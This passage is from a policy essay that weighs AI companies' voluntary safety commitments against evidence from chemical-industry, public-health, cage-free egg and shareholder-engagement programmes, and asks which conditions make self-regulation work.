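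The 2023 commitments show that a voluntary agreement need not be meant to replace regulation. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* announced them together with a plan to develop an executive order and pursue bipartisan legislation. The order came three months later and required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. It lasted until the next president took office, and the legislation never passed. The promises made in 2023 and 2026 were similar, but the 2023 administration presented them as a step towards binding rules, while the 2026 administration presented them as better than regulation.

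| Case | Chance of a binding rule beforehand | How people used voluntary practice | Likely effect on law |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Moderate: the president wanted one | As a first step | Helped prepare a short-lived executive order |
| SB 1047, 2024 | High: both houses had passed it | Mainly as an argument for the bill | No visible role in the veto |
| SB 53, 2025 | Fairly high | As a model for the text | Set a floor for disclosure |
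| RAISE Act, 2025 | High: both houses had passed it | Indirectly, through California's text | Helped bring a stronger bill down to that floor |
| White House accord, 2026 | Low: the president was opposed | As a reason to trust companies | Filled a gap, and may make it last longer |

New York's experience is the best evidence for the critics, but it suggests a different mechanism from the one they usually describe. Companies' promises didn't lead the state to abandon the RAISE Act, but Hochul replaced its strictest provision with rules that companies had largely accepted already. Voluntary practice may therefore affect how far a legislature goes more than whether it acts. If so, someone who designs a safety framework should expect lawmakers to copy its weakest acceptable version, and should try to include the most important safeguard before they do.

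This evidence includes only bills that somebody wrote. It would leave out a legislator who read a company's safety policy in 2023 and decided to work on housing instead, or a campaign that never started because its likely founder took a job at an evaluator.

Mark Zuckerberg told reporters after the signing that the accord was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) noted that the accord leaves room for federal legislation. The companies could show that they mean this, without giving up much, by supporting a bill that makes their four promises compulsory. Only Amodei has put forward a detailed plan for a law that would go that far. The six companies have until 31 December to hire their auditors, and New York's law takes effect the next day.

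## Evidence from other industries

AI companies made their first joint safety promises in 2023, and the signatories of the White House accord are still hiring their auditors. Other industries have relied on voluntary promises for decades. For some of them, researchers have measured changes in pollution, accidents, diets or the treatment of hens, by comparison with other places or earlier years.

### Responsible Care

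In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. In 1989 the main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Its codes listed more than 100 management practices but did not say how far a company should cut its pollution. Members set their own targets and graded their own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the late 1990s the association had expelled no company for falling short.

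King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with non-members using data on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical a plant released by toxicity, then compared the total with what a plant of that size in that industry would usually emit.

Companies that belonged to the programme in 1990 tended to be dirtier than others in their line of business. In the simpler comparisons, they also improved more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, but that test relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were cautious about saying that the programme did harm, and more confident that it had not helped members improve faster.

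The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the same years. A member could therefore have truthfully reported a large cut in pollution after joining the programme, even though non-members did at least as well. Similarly, AI companies' lists of what they have done since signing a pledge don't show whether the pledge made a difference.

Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members did not. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to the companies that stayed out. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. But a later analysis of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, which tried to correct for which companies chose to join, found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent.

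The results for accidents are better. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covers 2,963 plants over the same 14 years. It estimates that membership in the programme prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69 per cent. Matching members' plants with similar plants outside the programme gave a lower estimate of 0.66 accidents. Both estimates show an improvement, but its size is very uncertain.

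One possible reason for the difference is that an explosion injures a company's own workers and destroys its own equipment, while pollution mostly harms other people. A company therefore has reason to use information about preventing accidents even if nobody checks whether it does. If that is right, engagement with AI companies should help most with problems that also hurt the company, such as agents that mislead customers, and least with risks that fall mainly on everyone else.

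### What outside certification added

The trade association made outside certification compulsory from 2005, which let researchers test whether outside checks would fix a programme that had relied on companies' own reports.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It compared members' emissions before and after the change to third-party certification with those of plants outside the programme, and found no statistically detectable effect on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on their likelihood or severity.

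Both results are consistent with certification having had a small benefit, which could be hard to detect. The codes may also have given auditors the wrong thing to check. An auditor can confirm that a company has a procedure for reducing waste without learning whether the company's waste fell much. Auditors under the White House accord could face the same problem, since the companies define their own controls.

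Certification has become routine. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024) reports that nearly 1,200 of its members' plants undergo outside audits. Members' sulphur oxide emissions have reportedly fallen by 45 per cent since 2017, while their hazardous air pollutants have risen by 2 per cent and the number of plants reporting those pollutants has risen by 14 per cent. The association gives no figures for companies outside the programme, so these numbers don't show what membership contributed.

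### What the programme did for the industry's reputation

Responsible Care is also a rare case in which legitimation has been measured. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, measured how chemical companies' share prices changed when another company had an accident. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3 per cent of their value. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, it cost them about 1.1 per cent. After the programme began, the loss was negligible.

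The protection arose because accidents at companies that had joined the programme now did less damage to the rest of the industry. The time since Bhopal did not explain the change, so investors had not simply forgotten the disaster. Members' share prices were protected no more than those of non-members.

Investors may have had good reasons to worry less. Barnett and King point to greater openness with local communities and better coordination in emergencies, and the accident studies suggest that members' plants became safer. Share prices after accidents are also weak evidence of how investors judged pollution. Still, a voluntary programme with no effective penalties seems to have protected an industry's reputation while members' pollution fell no faster than other firms'.

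The shared reputation gives chemical companies a reason to improve each other's conduct. But King and Lenox warn that companies can protect a reputation, unlike a shared fishery, by changing what people think, whether or not the companies reduce their pollution.

### England's Responsibility Deal

The Public Health Responsibility Deal, which the British government launched in 2011, more closely resembles engagement with AI companies. It brought public health groups together with food and alcohol companies to agree on voluntary pledges. The health secretary promised that it would achieve more than legislation, faster and at lower cost. Eventually 776 organisations took part.

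*The Public Health Responsibility Deal* (Knai, Petticrew and colleagues, 2018) brings together the results of the official evaluation. The researchers read companies' plans and progress reports, interviewed participants, and judged how much of the reported activity the Deal had probably prompted.

| Area | Actions that the Deal probably or possibly prompted |
|---|---|
| Food | 26% |
| Physical activity | 15% |
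| Alcohol | 11% |
| Health at work | 7% |

Most of the rest appeared to be under way already. One business participant said that "99% of them will be what people are doing, anyway". These are the most direct measurements of additionality from any of the programmes here, and they are low. They are judgements based on what companies chose to report, because the Deal had no baseline or comparison group.

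Companies had a lot of influence over what counted as a pledge. Representatives of major industries held 16 of the 21 seats on the group that oversaw the Deal, and drinks companies or their trade associations held 11 of the 15 seats on the alcohol network. The companies mostly pledged to give people information. There was better evidence for measures that could reduce sales, such as higher prices or limits on marketing, but the companies did not choose those.

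Companies joined mainly to meet their social responsibility commitments and improve their reputations, and less to prevent regulation. Some food companies said they would prefer regulation, because it would stop competitors from benefiting without doing their share. AI company leaders have made a similar complaint about the AI race.

### Why the health groups left

Six health organisations that had joined the talks on alcohol refused to sign the resulting "responsibility deal" in March 2011. According to the BBC's *Health groups reject 'responsibility deal' on alcohol*, the organisers had asked them to sign to show a united front. Their endorsement was therefore part of what the organisers wanted from them, as the legitimation objection would predict.

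They gave their reasons in the Royal College of Physicians' *Key health organisations do not sign responsibility deal*. They said the pledges were not specific or measurable, and the process had put the industry's views first. Their proposals for health warnings on all drinks and an end to alcohol advertising in cinemas before films for under-18s had not been considered. They also said the government had not explained what it would do if the pledges failed. They wanted it to set out its next steps if the Deal had not met its objectives within 12 months, and to consider regulation if companies broke their promises.

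The complaint about measurement did not apply to every pledge. *Public-private partnerships and the politics of alcohol policy in England* quotes one in which companies promised to put unit content, official drinking guidelines and a pregnancy warning on more than 80 per cent of products by December 2013. Anyone could check whether companies had kept that promise, but Knai and colleagues considered information measures such as better labels unlikely to change how much people drank.

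The Faculty of Public Health, a professional body, stayed for two more years. John Ashton, its president at the time, described the dispute among its members in *Why the Faculty of Public Health withdrew from the Government's responsibility deal* (Ashton, 2013). Some members thought it was better to take part than to leave the companies unchallenged. Ashton believed the Faculty's representatives had helped prevent some of the worst excesses, though he gave no examples.

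The Faculty withdrew in July 2013, after the government made clear it would not introduce a minimum price for alcohol or plain packaging for cigarettes. Ashton said a group with limited resources had to use its influence where it would achieve the most. Cancer Research UK and others also withdrew. The Grocer, a trade magazine, reported that these departures left the food and drink industry largely in control of the Deal.

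Like Access Now after its year in the Partnership on AI, the Faculty decided that working with companies was the wrong way to pursue the laws it wanted. These cases are better evidence of the drawbacks of staying than of the benefits of leaving, because they do not show what either group achieved afterwards.

### Two voluntary salt programmes

England also allows a comparison of two kinds of voluntary programme. From 2003, the independent Food Standards Agency ran a campaign to cut the salt in processed food. It set targets for 85 types of food, measured salt in people's urine, and published the results. Companies took part voluntarily, but ministers repeatedly threatened to impose the targets by law. *Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and "Regulatory Scaffolding"* reports that between 2004 and 2011 the salt in breakfast cereals fell by 57 per cent and in sweet biscuits by 25 per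 cent.

When the Responsibility Deal took over in 2011, companies gained more freedom to set and monitor their own targets. The yearly drop in average salt intake then slowed from 0.20 to 0.11 grams a day for men, and from 0.12 to 0.07 for women. Researchers projected that the slower decline, if it continued, would lead to about 26,000 extra cases of heart disease and stroke between 2019 and 2025.

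Experts who commented in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at salt intake* mostly accepted the general lesson but doubted how much the data could prove. Alun Hughes, a professor at University College London, noted that nobody could verify whether salt intake would have kept falling at the earlier rate. Companies may have made the easiest cuts first. Tom Sanders of King's College London, whose past work had some food industry funding, thought progress had stalled partly because many people dislike unsalted food. The main analysis also used only two surveys from after the change.

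The comparison is still useful for AI because both programmes were voluntary. It suggests the terms of voluntary cooperation matter a great deal. When someone says voluntary measures "don't work" in public health, it helps to ask which of the two programmes they mean.

### Cage-free eggs

The campaign for cage-free eggs is the most encouraging case, and Holden Karnofsky uses it as a model for AI. Some groups, such as Compassion in World Farming, worked closely with food companies on how to make the change. Others, such as The Humane League, usually began with a private request and turned to petitions, protests and bad publicity if the company refused. Between 2015 and 2018, nearly all the biggest retailers, caterers and fast-food chains in America and Europe promised to switch to cage-free eggs.

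The request was for a company to pay somewhat more for one ingredient by a certain date, so the company could estimate the cost of agreeing. Campaigners who have negotiated with these companies say that a company simply compares costs and gives in once resisting would cost more than changing suppliers.

By 2023 almost 1,000 companies had kept their promises to go cage-free by the end of 2022. According to Lewis Bollard of Open Philanthropy, that was 88 per cent of the companies that had made such promises. Open Philanthropy funded many of the campaigns, so it had an interest in the result. The figure also counts companies rather than hens and leaves out pledges not yet due. Many large American grocers had given themselves until 2025, and a company that expects difficulty keeping its pledge has a reason to choose a late date.

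No study seems to have compared companies that faced campaigns with similar companies that did not. Some might have switched anyway as their customers' tastes changed. But low cost alone can't explain why companies switched, since switching was just as cheap before anyone campaigned.

The pledges did not prevent laws. Voters approved bans on selling eggs from caged hens in Massachusetts in 2016 and California in 2018, and several other states followed. The pledges may have helped by showing that the change was affordable, and companies that had already promised to switch had less reason to fight a law. But Californians had voted for larger cages in 2008, before most of the pledges, so public demand already existed. At the least, voluntary promises and binding laws advanced together, as one would expect from Dana and Nadler's experiments.

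### Shareholders who ask for change

Investors often try to influence companies through private letters and meetings. *Active Ownership* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2015) studied 2,152 such attempts by one large investor at 613 American companies between 1999 and 2009. The investor counted 18 per cent as successful. Success was more likely when the company cared about its reputation and could afford the change, and when investors worked together on environmental and social issues.

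That success rate is hard to interpret, because the investor chose which companies to approach and judged the results. Some of the companies might have made the same changes without a letter. In *The Impact of Climate Engagement*, Heeb and Kölbel report an experiment that addresses this problem. A company that compiles stock market indices wrote to 300 companies, chosen at random from 1,227, and encouraged them to commit to a science-based climate target if they wanted to stay in its climate indices. A year later, 21.0 per cent of the companies that got the letter had made the commitment, compared with 15.7 per cent of the others.

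The difference of 5.3 percentage points means roughly one extra commitment for every 19 letters, which is a good result for so little effort. It is the cleanest evidence from any of these fields that a request can change what companies promise. It also shows how easily people can overestimate their influence. The index company could have counted all 63 commitments among the companies it wrote to as successes, but about 47 of them would probably have happened anyway. And a company that commits to setting a target may not go on to cut its emissions.

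### Which conditions made a difference

People who study self-regulation tend to recommend the same things. Andrew King says in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes draw on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, have impartial checks, and can revise their rules. The cases fit this advice fairly well, but they rarely show which of these features made a programme effective.

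| Programme | What a company risked by refusing or failing | Promise | Who checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | Little | Adopt management practices | The company itself | Pollution fell no faster than elsewhere, but accidents may have fallen |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Loss of certification | Adopt management practices | Outside auditors | No detectable further gain |
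| Salt programme, 2003–10 | A law | Numerical targets for each food | An independent agency | Salt intake fell steadily |
| Responsibility Deal | Little | Mostly vague pledges | Mainly the companies | 7 to 26 per cent of actions were additional |
| Cage-free campaigns | Protests and bad publicity | A specific change by a set date | Campaigners | 88 per cent of companies met deadlines that had passed |
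| Climate letters | Removal from an index | A commitment to set a target | The index company | 5.3 points more commitments |

A credible threat has the most support. All three programmes with clearly good results had one, and activist models predict that it matters. But no study varied the threat by itself. The index company's letter combined a threat with a feasible request, and the other companies got no letter. When England's salt programme changed, the threat, the targets and the monitoring all weakened at once.

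The case for measurable promises rests on a similar pattern. Promises about salt and eggs set precise targets and succeeded, while codes for chemicals and alcohol were vague and failed. But companies may be more willing to make precise promises when they already expect to keep them, and nobody has tested precise and vague versions of the same promise against each other.

Researchers have directly tested outside verification in the chemical industry and found no detectable improvement. Verification might still be necessary, since threatening companies that break the rules is useless if nobody can tell which ones have. But the chemical studies give reason to doubt that auditors can fix a programme with undemanding rules.

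The evidence on penalties is the thinnest. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies set up after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The institute twice gave the federal regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The scholar Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. That judgement comes from a history of one industry, and nuclear companies faced less competition than AI companies do.

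### How well the comparisons fit AI

The leading AI companies could find it easier to cooperate than 1,500 chemical companies did, because there are only a few of them. Each can watch the others, and one may care enough about the industry's reputation to bear more than its share of the cost. The nuclear industry's institute also had few members. After Three Mile Island, its founding chairman said each company was "a hostage of each other licensee". The Hugging Face break-in gave AI companies reason to see themselves the same way.

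The small number of AI companies also makes success harder to prove, because researchers would learn little from sending letters to a random half of six companies. The kind of company that joins voluntary programs may also differ between industries. Dirtier chemical companies were more likely to join Responsible Care, while the members of the Frontier Model Forum scored best in the audit of the White House commitments. A simple comparison of members and nonmembers would therefore probably make engagement with AI companies look more effective than it is.

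AI also changes faster than the problems food companies pledged to fix. Hens' cages posed the same problem when a company made its pledge as when the pledge fell due, and the salt programme gave companies four years to meet their targets, with a review after two. Anthropic's responsible scaling policy went through several versions in less than four years, and its hardest promises concerned models and safeguards that did not yet exist. Food companies knew roughly what cage-free eggs would cost, but an AI company that promises to wait for a safeguard may be promising a delay of unknown length while competing for what it believes is an enormous prize.

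This makes the egg campaign a poor guide to the largest requests. The threat of bad publicity can persuade a company to accept a slightly higher egg bill, but it may be far too weak to persuade one to give up a technological lead. The race does give outsiders some leverage, since even a short disruption could hurt a company that fears falling behind. Engagement should work best when it asks for something that places a known and limited burden on the company, such as an outside review or a filter on information about biological weapons.

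AI companies depend on scarce staff, unlike breweries and egg buyers. OpenAI's employees forced Sam Altman's return within days, and a company that loses its best researchers to a rival can't quickly replace them. If those employees cared enough about a safeguard to leave over it, they could threaten the company more than any of the campaigns described here did. Evidence from other industries may therefore understate what engagement through staff can achieve. So far, though, researchers have used this power more effectively to protect their company than to change its safety policy.

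The comparisons may also overstate what engagement can do, because partial success is worth more in the other industries. If 88 per cent of food companies keep their promises, most of the hens that advocates wanted to help are better off. With AI, as Rob Wiblin objected, the most reckless company may decide the outcome. Nearly all of these studies report averages across companies, and we can learn little about that company from an average.

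Perhaps the largest difference is that safety is harder to measure in AI. Researchers could judge Responsible Care only because federal law required chemical plants to report their toxic releases every year, whether or not they had joined the program. King and Lenox wrote that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI risk has no unit comparable to a pound of arsenic or a gram of salt, and we can infer little about how likely a catastrophe was from the fact that none happened. But California and New York now require the largest AI companies to report serious incidents. If the states published those reports in a common format with company names, researchers could begin to compare companies on what their systems did as well as on what the companies promised in their policies.
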